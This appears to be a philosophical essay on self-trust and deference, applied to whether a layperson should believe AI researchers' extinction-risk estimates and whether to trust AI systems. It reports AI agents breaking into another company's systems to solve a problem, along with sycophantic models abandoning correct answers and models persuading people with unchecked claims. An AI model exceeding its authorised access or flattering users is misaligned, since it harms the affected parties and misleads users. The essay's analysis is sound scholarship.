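Spear describes a case in which a woman should lower her self-trust. Qualified doctors diagnose her with early Alzheimer's disease, and friends and relatives she trusts point to particular things she has recently forgotten. The sources are partly independent, she can check the examples, and the diagnosis concerns only certain abilities. Spear thinks the woman would be arrogant to dismiss the diagnosis, but should distrust herself only as far as the evidence goes. Lee's clinic gave Lee no such evidence, and calling her a problem patient gave her no reason to think she was wrong about what she needed.

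Paula's case is harder because her self-trust is damaged even though her doubt is reasonable given her evidence. She isn't to blame for this. Spear holds a victim partly responsible for giving in only if she had good enough reasons to trust herself and was psychologically able to recognise them, and he thinks many victims don't meet these conditions.

In the film, a detective sees the lights dim as Paula does, and she learns that she had been seeing correctly. By Foley's standard, she can now trust her eyes again, and she should also stop believing that she made the other mistakes she accepted on Gregory's word. If Jones is right, she may still doubt herself long after that, and will recover sooner among people who believe what she tells them.

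## AI risk: trusting researchers or one's own contrary intuitions

Suppose a woman reads that many AI researchers think AI might kill everyone or leave people permanently powerless, and the idea strikes her as absurd. The researchers know far more about AI than she does, and the consistency arguments give her some reason to trust them, but that trust conflicts with her trust in herself. Paula recovered some trust in her eyes when a detective saw the same lights dim. No witness can help this woman in the same way, because the predicted catastrophe hasn't happened.

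She may have come across the idea in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the leading companies were racing to build systems they can't control. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human values, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* adds that this was his personal view, and that he thinks the risk from present models is low. Other researchers have estimated different things. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving at about 50 per cent, with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

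### How opinion stands

AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 10 per cent replied, and the organisers analysed 1,580 answers. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more.

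The answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared, and the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at those venues. A newer source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026 the institute questioned its panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting contests. It asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

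| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI remains a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10 per cent in this table and the 10 per cent in the AI Impacts survey measure different things. The first assumes rapid progress and requires hundreds of millions of deaths, whereas the AI Impacts question has no date and counts a permanent loss of human power even if nobody dies. The institute's summary reports medians without the number of respondents or the spread. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the panel, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts.

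Other recent surveys use looser definitions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts, whose results came out in June 2026, judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The panel counted losses of over $100 billion as a catastrophe. In a poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8 per cent found it not at all plausible. However, Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable) as their main concern.

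Debate has not brought the two sides together. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid experts and superforecasters to persuade one another about such risks. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the institute's 2023 follow-up with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. The two groups were still far apart at the end.

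### Giving every researcher the same trust

If the woman is a universalist, she has some reason to believe what any researcher believes, sceptics included. Suppose she counts each researcher who gave 10 per cent or more as slight evidence that the risk is that high, and each who gave less as equally slight evidence that it isn't. When the AI Impacts organisers combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 researchers gave at least 10 per cent, so the two groups almost cancel out. If she sets the threshold at 25 per cent instead, only 26 per cent are above it and most of the evidence favours the sceptics, so her result depends mainly on the threshold she chooses.

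If she thinks the chance is one in a million, universal trust still gives her a reason to reconsider, because about three-quarters of the researchers gave at least 1 per cent. But if by "absurd" she means about 1 per cent, roughly a quarter of them gave that figure or a lower one.

A universalist must also count the opinions of strangers who know nothing about AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only a 35 per cent chance that AI would cause even 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, while the median expert gave 62 per cent. The samples were different, but it is hard to see how one coherent opinion could produce both results.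 The public's answers probably depend a lot on how the pollster puts the question, which makes them weak evidence in either direction.

### What the researchers' authority rests on

The woman does better to ask which researchers have specialised authority on this question. Their training is a good reason to believe them about how AI systems work and where they fail, but a weaker reason to believe them about catastrophe, which also depends on politics, weapons and economics. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance on the automation of every occupation only by 2098. The two outcomes sound almost the same, and the organisers don't know why the dates are 56 years apart. People with a settled picture of the future of AI would not answer like that, which is a reason to put less trust in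 both the worried researchers and the sceptical ones.

Forecasting records don't much separate the more worried experts from the less worried superforecasters either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the 2022 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve on three standard tests. This modestly supports the worried side, since the institute's panel thinks faster progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely, though people who forecast test scores correctly may still misjudge the consequences.

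Survey results depend on who chooses to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These researchers might expect powerful AI soon and also expect it to go well. People who find the question misguided, meanwhile, may not reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions presupposed the worriers' point of view. AI Impacts' *FAQ* partly answers this complaint by explaining that researchers were randomly given one of three versions of the extinction question, and the median answer to each was 5 or 10 per cent. The result therefore holds under some changes of wording, but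 all three versions still ask about extinction, and nobody knows how the people who didn't take part would have answered.

An extreme case shows how strong selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people attending a talk on the subject at Harvard, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. Many AI safety researchers chose the field because they were already worried, so their worry doesn't show that studying the subject makes people worried. Likewise, if a sceptic went into AI because it seemed harmless and useful, their lack of worry doesn't show that studying AI makes people less worried.

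The effect of commercial interest on researchers' warnings is harder to judge than it looks. Some people suspect that the warnings advertise how powerful a company's products are. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Coxon, who had just left the industry, denying that this is a "marketing stunt". Hubinger still works in the industry, but he said his employer had no plan yet for controlling AI far more capable than people, which is hard to explain as advertising. Researchers whose companies want to avoid regulation have the opposite motive, to play the danger down. Coxon also says that executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. If he is right, the woman can't rely on their public statements to show what they believe, as Foley assumes people can when he discusses trust.

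The last difficulty is that the researchers' opinions may share a source. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Kauk thinks they were probably echoing published expert polls, among other things, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Human researchers read the same polls, but their answers vary much more (in the 2023 survey the middle nine-tenths ran from 0 to 70 per cent), so they aren't simply copying. Still, if their errors are correlated at 0.5, the average of even 1,580 answers is only about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. People may also say 10 per cent to mean that something is unlikely but serious. Geoffrey Hinton, who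 won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade was not unreasonable, and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

### When an intuition deserves trust

The woman's own source is her intuition that the idea is absurd. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when such intuitions are worth trusting. Kahneman was known for studying mistakes in intuitive judgement, and Klein for studying experts such as fire commanders, who often know what to do without being able to explain why, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the person must have had enough practice in it, with prompt and clear feedback. A nurse who has cared for hundreds of premature babies may sense an infection before the tests show it. A person who picks shares may have worked just as long and feel just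 as sure, but share prices are too irregular for him to learn much from them. Kahneman and Klein warned that people can't tell from their own confidence whether their intuitions are reliable.

A catastrophe caused by AI meets neither condition. There has never been one, so nobody has practiced predicting one. A researcher who trains AI systems every week may have excellent intuitions about whether a training run is going wrong, because she finds out within days. But Kahneman and Klein noticed that professionals can have real expertise in one part of their work and none in another, and often don't know where the boundary lies. The researcher's feeling about the end of humanity isn't backed by expertise, and neither is the woman's.

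The woman might object that she does have relevant experience, since people have predicted the end of the world many times and always been wrong. But the record would look like this whether or not the danger was real, because nobody would survive to write down a correct prediction. Her argument would be stronger if it were about predictions of lesser disasters from new technology, since people could have recorded the correct ones. She would then be relying on a record that other people can also examine, not on an intuition.

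An objection gives other people something specific to answer, which a sense of absurdity does not. If the woman says that chatbots are harmless, Hubinger can agree about the present ones and explain that he means later systems. If she says that software does only what people tell it to, someone can point to the 700 AI agents at OpenAI that, according to the Los Angeles Times, broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. She might also say that a smaller disaster would frighten governments into acting before a larger one happened, an objection that some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised. Others on both sides of the panel agreed that rapid progress would leave governments less time to act, so she can consider whether warnings would come early enough.

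A feeling that AI risk is absurd contains no reasons that anyone could check. The feeling usually depends on how unfamiliar a claim is, and a true claim about an unprecedented event would feel as strange as a false one. It could be evidence if people had it more often about false claims than about true ones. Likewise, a researcher who can't sleep because of AI has shown how much the possibility frightens him, but his dread adds nothing to the reasons he can give.

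### Combining 1 per cent with 10 per cent

Suppose that the woman thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and takes the researchers' median of 10 per cent as their answer. One way to combine the two is to average the logarithms of the odds. Her odds are 1 to 99 and theirs are 1 to 9. If w is the weight she gives the researchers, the combined odds are

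(1/99)^(1 − w) × (1/9)^w

With equal weights, this gives odds of about 1 to 30, or 3.2 per cent. If she gives the researchers a weight of 0.8, the odds are about 1 to 14.5, or 6.4 per cent. Averaging the probabilities with the same weights would give 5.5 and 8.2 per cent.

The two methods differ most when somebody is extremely confident. If the woman had started at one in a million, the simple average at equal weights would still be about 5 per cent, which hardly reflects her opinion, while averaging the log-odds would give 0.03 per cent, which hardly reflects the researchers' opinion. So she should average log-odds only if she has thought carefully about her own figure. If she writes down one in a million to express how silly the idea seems, that feeling will determine the result.

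An outsider who gives the researchers' view and her own equal weight treats all the researchers together as one judge no better than she is. She could justify that if she thought nearly all of them had made the same mistake, or if she had an objection most of them had never considered, but a feeling of absurdity is not enough. If she gives the researchers a weight of 0.8, she treats them as worth four independent people who judge as well as she does. That would be right if each researcher were only as accurate as she is and their errors were correlated at about 0.25, or if their errors were more correlated but each judged better than she does. Since they know more about AI and she has thought about it for an afternoon, something near 0.8 seems easier to defend. But nobody has measured these correlations for AI risk, so her choice of weight is itself a judgement. If she gave the researchers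 0.4, roughly the weight people give to advice in experiments, her estimate would be 2.6 per cent.

She can also separate how fast AI will improve from how dangerous it would be at each speed. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 are 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress. If she accepted those estimates, and slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a 10 per cent chance of rapid progress would imply a 2.8 per cent chance of catastrophe (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2). A 50 per cent chance would imply 6 per cent. Much of her disagreement with a worried researcher may therefore be about how fast AI will improve. People can observe that from year to year, so she has good reason to listen to whoever has been right about it so far.

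One of Hanania's readers commented that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for much the same policies. If so, the difference between 3.2 and 6.4 per cent matters less than the difference between either figure and zero. This is plausible for cheap measures, such as more research on AI safety, which 72 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents supported, but less so for expensive ones, such as slowing AI development. When the same researchers were asked which worldwide pace of AI development would make them most hopeful, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the present one.

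### The dispute about modesty

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who later worked on biosecurity, would have the woman give her own estimate almost no weight. In his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, he argues that on most questions people should pay hardly any attention to which view they find most persuasive, and should adopt something like the consensus of an idealised group of experts. He distinguishes how likely a claim seems to a person from how likely she should think it, all things considered. The woman could still say that AI catastrophe seems 1 per cent likely to her while basing her plans on 10 per cent.

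Lewis gives several reasons why someone who disagrees with an expert should defer. An onlooker who knew only the two people's qualifications would side with the expert, and she should too, because being one of them gives her no extra information about who is right. Experts have usually heard the arguments that persuade her and taken them into account, so she would count those arguments twice if she adjusted the experts' estimates for them. If she says that the experts are biased, she has to show that she is less biased. Lewis wants people to report both their own estimate and the one they reach after deferring, since a group in which everyone repeats the consensus as their own view will look more certain than it is.

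Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest people to warn about AI, attacked this sort of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), published within weeks of Lewis's essay. He thinks a person should ask whether the experts' institutions reward them for being right. He had sided with economists who said the Bank of Japan was printing too little money, and he thought events later bore them out. The bank's officials lost nothing personally by being wrong. He also describes treating his wife's winter depression. The usual light box hadn't worked, so he hung up far more lamps than any study had tried, and it helped. Nobody had an incentive to run that study. He doesn't think outsiders can often beat experts from scratch, but he thinks they can often tell which side of an expert dispute is right.

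The obvious reply from Lewis's side is that every crank thinks the experts have bad incentives. Yudkowsky had answered a version of this in 2006 by pointing out that people who are dreaming don't know that they are dreaming, but it doesn't follow that people who are awake should doubt that they are awake. He is right, but this helps only someone who has what the crank lacks, such as a record of successful predictions or an argument that survives criticism, and nobody has such a record on AI catastrophe.

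Yudkowsky's test applies to AI researchers. They get jobs and promotions for their papers and products, and hardly ever for good forecasts of disaster, so the woman has some reason to discount their median. But this gives her no reason to think that the true figure is lower. Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, thinks it is far higher. Overruling the experts on this basis has led him towards certainty and would lead her to 1 per cent. At least one of them is badly wrong, which counts in Lewis's favour.

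Lewis's advice has its own difficulty with AI, because somebody has to decide who the experts are. AI researchers, superforecasters and people who work on AI safety give quite different answers, and most of the evidence about their competence is ambiguous. Lewis accepts that a person needs some judgement of her own to pick the experts, but denies that this entitles her to use it on everything else. That is fair when nearly everyone agrees on who the experts are, as they do with doctors. When they don't, her choice of experts will largely determine what she concludes, as her own opinion did before.

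Later writers have tended to distinguish different kinds of deference. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, suggested in 2020 that people may reasonably act on an argument without checking every step, as long as they keep track of the steps they have taken on trust and feel free to say which ones don't convince them. In 2022 Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguished adopting someone's belief from going along with their decision. The woman could do only the second, voting for AI safety measures that most researchers support while telling a friend that she thinks the danger is remote.

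### Changes of mind she can foresee

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has an argument that doesn't depend on trusting researchers. In a 2021 report on the risk from AI systems that seek power, he estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent. The next year he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. In *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (2023), he describes how the danger came to feel more real to him when he saw more capable systems, even though he had expected them. He thinks people often know that they will worry more once they see very capable AI, but don't worry accordingly now.

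A person who expects to learn should already hold the average of the opinions she might come to have, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one. Suppose the woman puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will do most scientific research without supervision within five years, and she admits that she would then put the risk at 10 per cent. Her own opinions therefore imply that her present figure should be at least 3 per cent (0.3 × 10), even if the risk is zero in every other case. In general, someone at 1 per cent who expects to learn should think it at most 10 per cent likely that she will ever raise her estimate to 10 per cent, and at most 2 per cent likely that she will ever raise it to 50.

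Saying that she might also become less worried doesn't help her, because the calculation already assumes zero risk if AI doesn't get that far. She can lower her estimate of how likely such AI is, or decide that it wouldn't frighten her much after all. Either would be reasonable if she has grounds for it, but many people who find AI catastrophe absurd have probably never asked themselves the question.

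Some evidence suggests that experts fail to allow for changes they could foresee. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 its panel raised its expectations of AI's impact by 2040. In the four AI Impacts surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved earlier each time, from 2061 to 2059, 2047 and 2042. Different people answered each survey, and even good forecasters can be surprised repeatedly in the same direction. But researchers whose forecasts have moved the same way three times in a row should consider whether they are still adjusting them too slowly.

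Like van Fraassen's Reflection principle, the argument doesn't cover changes of mind that have causes other than evidence. If the woman foresees that another week of headlines like those of September 2026 will frighten her, and that the fright will fade by Christmas, she should leave it out of the calculation. It is hard to tell in advance whether a change of mind will come from fright or from learning, but she can make it easier by writing down now what she would have to see AI do before she took the danger seriously. If AI then does it and the idea still seems absurd to her, she has good reason to think that the feeling never depended on the evidence.

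## Whether the arguments extend to the judgments of AI systems

The woman who finds AI catastrophe absurd could also put the question to an AI system, as Kauk did with 241 language models. A language model is a program that learns from an enormous collection of text to predict how a text will continue. Its developers then train it further, partly by rewarding answers that people like. Foley's and Zagzebski's arguments depend on what people have in common, and a model shares only some of it. So even if consistency requires the woman to give some trust to Anonymous, it may not require her to give any to the model.

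### Shared influence and similar faculties

Suppose someone asks an AI model whether a cough medicine works. The model learned from the writing of many people, including many who influenced her. Foley's argument from shared influence commits her to giving those people some trust, so it may seem to commit her to trusting the model too.

The argument from self-trust supports a person's trust in her teachers. An AI model may have learned from the same teachers, but it may have learned badly, and it also learned from sources she doesn't trust, such as horoscopes and advertisements. She has a reason to trust whatever it took from sources she trusts, but she often can't tell where an answer came from.

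The argument applies better to people who have already learned a lot from AI. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of American news articles. If a woman learned nearly everything she knows about tax from a chatbot, she can't consistently trust those beliefs and think the chatbot unreliable about tax, but she could remove the inconsistency by doubting the beliefs. She also can't test the chatbot by noticing that it agrees with her, since her beliefs came from it. Roxanne makes the same mistake when she tests a petrol gauge against beliefs she got by reading it.

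Foley's argument from similar minds requires the model to have faculties broadly like hers. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it doesn't, and list seven differences:

| Fault line | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perceive a physical and social world | Start from text |
| Parsing | See situations, with objects and agents | Split text into short strings |
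| Experience | Remember events and have learned concepts | Store associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an answer |
| Value | Have something at stake in a judgement | Predict likely words |

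Some of these contrasts are too sharp. A model can answer that it doesn't know. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that the probabilities large models gave to multiple-choice answers roughly matched how often those answers were right, provided the questions were in a suitable format. A model's expressions of doubt are a useful warning if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones, even if, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues believe, there is no sense of uncertainty behind the words.

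The differences still matter because, under BP2, Fricker's principle about the features that explain reliability, the woman can extend her self-trust only to those who share what makes her reliable. She is reliable about whether her back door is locked because she can go and look, which a model working from text can't do. She is reliable about chemistry because she had lessons, and the model has learned from far more chemistry books than she has. The reverse was true of Anonymous, whose ordinary human faculties made him reliable about rain but not about cough medicine. So a model may have more in common with her on the interesting questions than on the dull ones, if learning from textbooks does for it what lessons did for her. The fault lines are a reason to doubt that, and testing the model on chemistry would settle the question better than comparing it with her.

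The evidence that language models judge as people do is mostly about mistakes. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) reported that language models, like people, show belief bias when they judge arguments. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the errors of three models with those of human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT came out, the models' pattern of error across five subject areas closely resembled the forecasters' (a correlation of 0.87). But five areas are very few, and the resemblance disappeared for later questions. If the resemblance is real, the woman has reason to expect human mistakes from the model as well as human knowledge.

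Zagzebski's argument from treating like cases alike covers other selves and human beings, so it doesn't extend to an AI model unless the model is a self. This matters most for moral questions, where nobody can establish a track record. Mogensen's principle gives another person's moral intuition the same initial weight as one's own, but it is unclear whether a model has moral intuitions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention research in which models' answers ruled out harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but allowed torturing her to prevent it. That looks less like an intuition than like the result of training against approving of harassment that didn't carry over to torture, which is worse.

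### Whether the model cares about the truth

Zagzebski's argument from conscientiousness would apply to a model only if the model cared about the truth. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that a model cares about nothing, because its training only adjusts numbers to reduce prediction errors or increase rewards. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review article that has not been peer-reviewed, adds that developers train models to satisfy users, not to be accurate. That is only partly right, because developers also reward correct answers to mathematical and programming problems, which a computer can check.

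Marchal and colleagues think the question about caring can be left open. They ask for what they call epistemically virtuous behaviour, meaning that the system avoids false statements, is honest about the limits of its knowledge, and revises its conclusions when the evidence changes. They hold that a system that does this reliably serves the same function as an honest person, whatever happens inside it.

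This is reasonable where people have observed the behaviour. But caring about the truth also helps explain why a person will be careful in situations that nobody has tested. A doctor who wants her patients to recover will take care with a rare disease that never came up in her exams. Someone who knows only that a model behaved well in its tests has less reason to expect it to behave well elsewhere.

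### Sincerity

Foley could set sincerity aside because he imagined having a list of a person's beliefs. Nobody has such a list for a model. The woman has only its answers, and she needs to know whether it would have given the same ones if she had wanted to hear something else.

DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, recounts Fricker's earlier account, on which a hearer should believe what a speaker says if the best explanation of why they said it is that they are sincere and competent. A model may instead have said something because training made it more likely to agree with the user, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked three leading models mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The models gave way in about 58 per cent of cases, moving from a wrong answer to a right one in 44 per cent of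 cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 15 per cent. Newer models may do better, but the test shows why a model's agreement can be weak evidence that the user is right.

Suppose the woman is 60 per cent sure of something, and a model would agree with her 95 per cent of the time if she is right. If it would agree only 5 per cent of the time when she is wrong, its agreement should make her about 97 per cent sure. If it would agree half the time when she is wrong, its agreement should make her only 74 per cent sure. In either case, its disagreement should lower her confidence to 13 per cent or less. She will therefore learn more by asking a question that doesn't reveal her opinion.

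A hearer who doubts a person's sincerity can ask for reasons, and many models now display some reasoning before they answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this displayed reasoning is a poor guide. Producing intermediate text can make the final answer more accurate, but studies have found that the text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Users often see only a summary of the text, which a smaller model may have written.

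Lack and colleagues argue that displayed reasoning makes a model look like a thinker, and so like something a person could hand a judgement to. They don't claim that it makes people defer more. To defer, users must also believe that the model knows more than they do. People know that their neighbours think, but wouldn't let most of them calculate a dose of medicine. The argument is conceptual, so the size of any effect remains unknown. Lack and colleagues also recommend discouraging people from asking models for their reasons. This goes too far, because a user can check a displayed sum or look up a cited case without believing that this is how the model got its answer.

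### A tested record

An epistemic egoist needs only evidence that the model is reliable on the subject, not any of these comparisons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, works out how she should then treat the model's output. He thinks some systems can be authorities because they are better placed than their users to reach the truth. On the view he calls AI preemptionism, a user should replace her own reasons with such a system's output, as Zagzebski recommends with human authorities.

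Lange rejects this because users may mistake a good record for infallibility and assume that the system has already considered what they know. Systems also seldom hesitate in a way that would warn of a mistake. And a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained output has no reasoning left with which to notice that it is wrong. He proposes that the output should count heavily alongside the user's reasons. She defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference if:

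1. the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
2. there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
3. a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees; or
4. she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of these holds, she simply defers, so the proposal is closer to pre-emption with a list of defeaters than Lange suggests. The fourth condition will cause most of the trouble, because it leaves people to decide for themselves whether a system might plausibly have missed something. A doctor who has examined the patient may well know something that isn't in the scan, but people who overrate their own judgement can nearly always think of something the system might have missed. Lange thinks few current systems satisfy his requirements, though some come close, including medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous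 clinical tests.

Marchal and colleagues, who all work at Google, discuss systems that look for information and act on it with little supervision. Besides virtuous behaviour, they require competence and falsifiability. A competent system meets agreed standards in each domain before anyone deploys it there, tells established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and updates related facts when one of them changes. A falsifiable system provides a trail of evidence that others can audit, and states the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. They admit that the reasoning current systems display often falls short of this. They also foresee systems that know more than their examiners, and suggest judging these by whether their reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. Testability is the most useful of the three, since the brain in a vat was perfectly consistent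 but still mistaken.

Developers can at least collect a record for a model faster than for a person, because they can ask it thousands of questions in a day. Roush's rule for correcting confidence therefore suits models well. Spiro asked three models from 2024 for probabilities on 568 questions that Metaculus had already resolved. On average their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 8, 12 and 15 percentage points, and all three models tended to overestimate how likely events were. Some of the models may have been trained on text that contained the answers, in which case these figures would make them look more accurate than they are. A user who knew of the tendency to overestimate could lower the probabilities without having a view on whether the model's mind is like hers.

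A system's similarity to people still matters once it has a track record, because a new case is never quite the same as the ones tested. If a trainee doctor has correctly diagnosed 300 ordinary chest infections, her supervisors have some idea how she will manage an unusual one, because they know how people's abilities usually go together. Lack and colleagues warn against making the same inference from a model's success at a narrow task. The less a system resembles people, the more closely its tests have to match its actual use. A perfect score on 300 cases is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time would get one about once in 20 attempts.

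### Asking several models

Under Lange's third condition, a user may want to consult a second system. This helps only if the systems make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 33 per cent of the time. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to mark other models' answers overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it would have made itself.

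*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but a user has no way to tell which. The vote may have done worse than the best model partly because it included weaker models. People are also drawn to tempting wrong answers, so the figures don't prove that models are more alike than human exam candidates are.

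Spiro's headline figure needs more caution, because his way of measuring errors can make unrelated forecasters look alike. He found that the three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the models equivalent to about 1.2 unrelated judges by the formula for a group's effective size. He contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But he measured each error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, and all three models faced the same outcomes. Two people who independently picked random probabilities between 30 and 70 per cent, for events that happened half the time, would show a correlation of about 0.95 by this measure. Kim and colleagues' comparison of wrong answers is better evidence that a second model adds less than a second opinion should.

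### Authorities or instruments

Philosophers disagree about whether a reliable AI system is an authority or only something to rely on. The usual view is that giving testimony requires an intention to communicate, which present systems probably lack. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, explains that Rico Hauswald would revise the concept of an epistemic authority so that it can include AI systems as well as people. Bell would keep the concept as it is and reason about a system as if it were a human testifier, the way scientists use a model, while keeping track of where the comparison fails. DuVall argues that language models can be credible experts in the right conditions, but that none of the three main theories of testimony makes them credible as ordinary speakers.

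On the other side, Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that a language model can't deserve trust because it has no internal means of forming, holding or revising beliefs. They think a model does harm even when it is accurate, because people get an answer without the work of judging whether to believe it. Lack and colleagues compare trust in machines with trust in a washing machine's display of the time remaining. People learn from experience how far to believe the display, without thinking the machine has expertise.

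Present AI systems are probably instruments, as some insist, but this does little to weaken the evidence they provide. On Dormandy's account, Foley's and Zagzebski's arguments concern mere reliance, so they don't require the model to be a person. Treating a system as an instrument does draw attention to its makers' motives. A company may profit from a chatbot that flatters its customers, whereas nobody gains when a thermometer reads two degrees high. DuVall gives these motives as one reason why a model can have expertise and still not be credible as an ordinary speaker.

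### Reflection and a persuasive system

In the first study reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in an online panel rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

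In the first two studies, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which would leave a listener about 23 seconds to consider each claim. When the researchers limited AI to messages about as long and as slow as the debaters', it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners' impression that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

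This creates a problem for conscientious reflection. A woman who examines her new opinion after such a conversation may find she has more reasons for it than she had for the old one. But the system supplied those reasons, and she hasn't checked them. She had only 23 seconds per claim, too little time for the severe criticism that Foley's standard requires. Gregory had to gaslight Paula into doubting her memory, but the system can overload the woman's faculties without weakening her trust in them.

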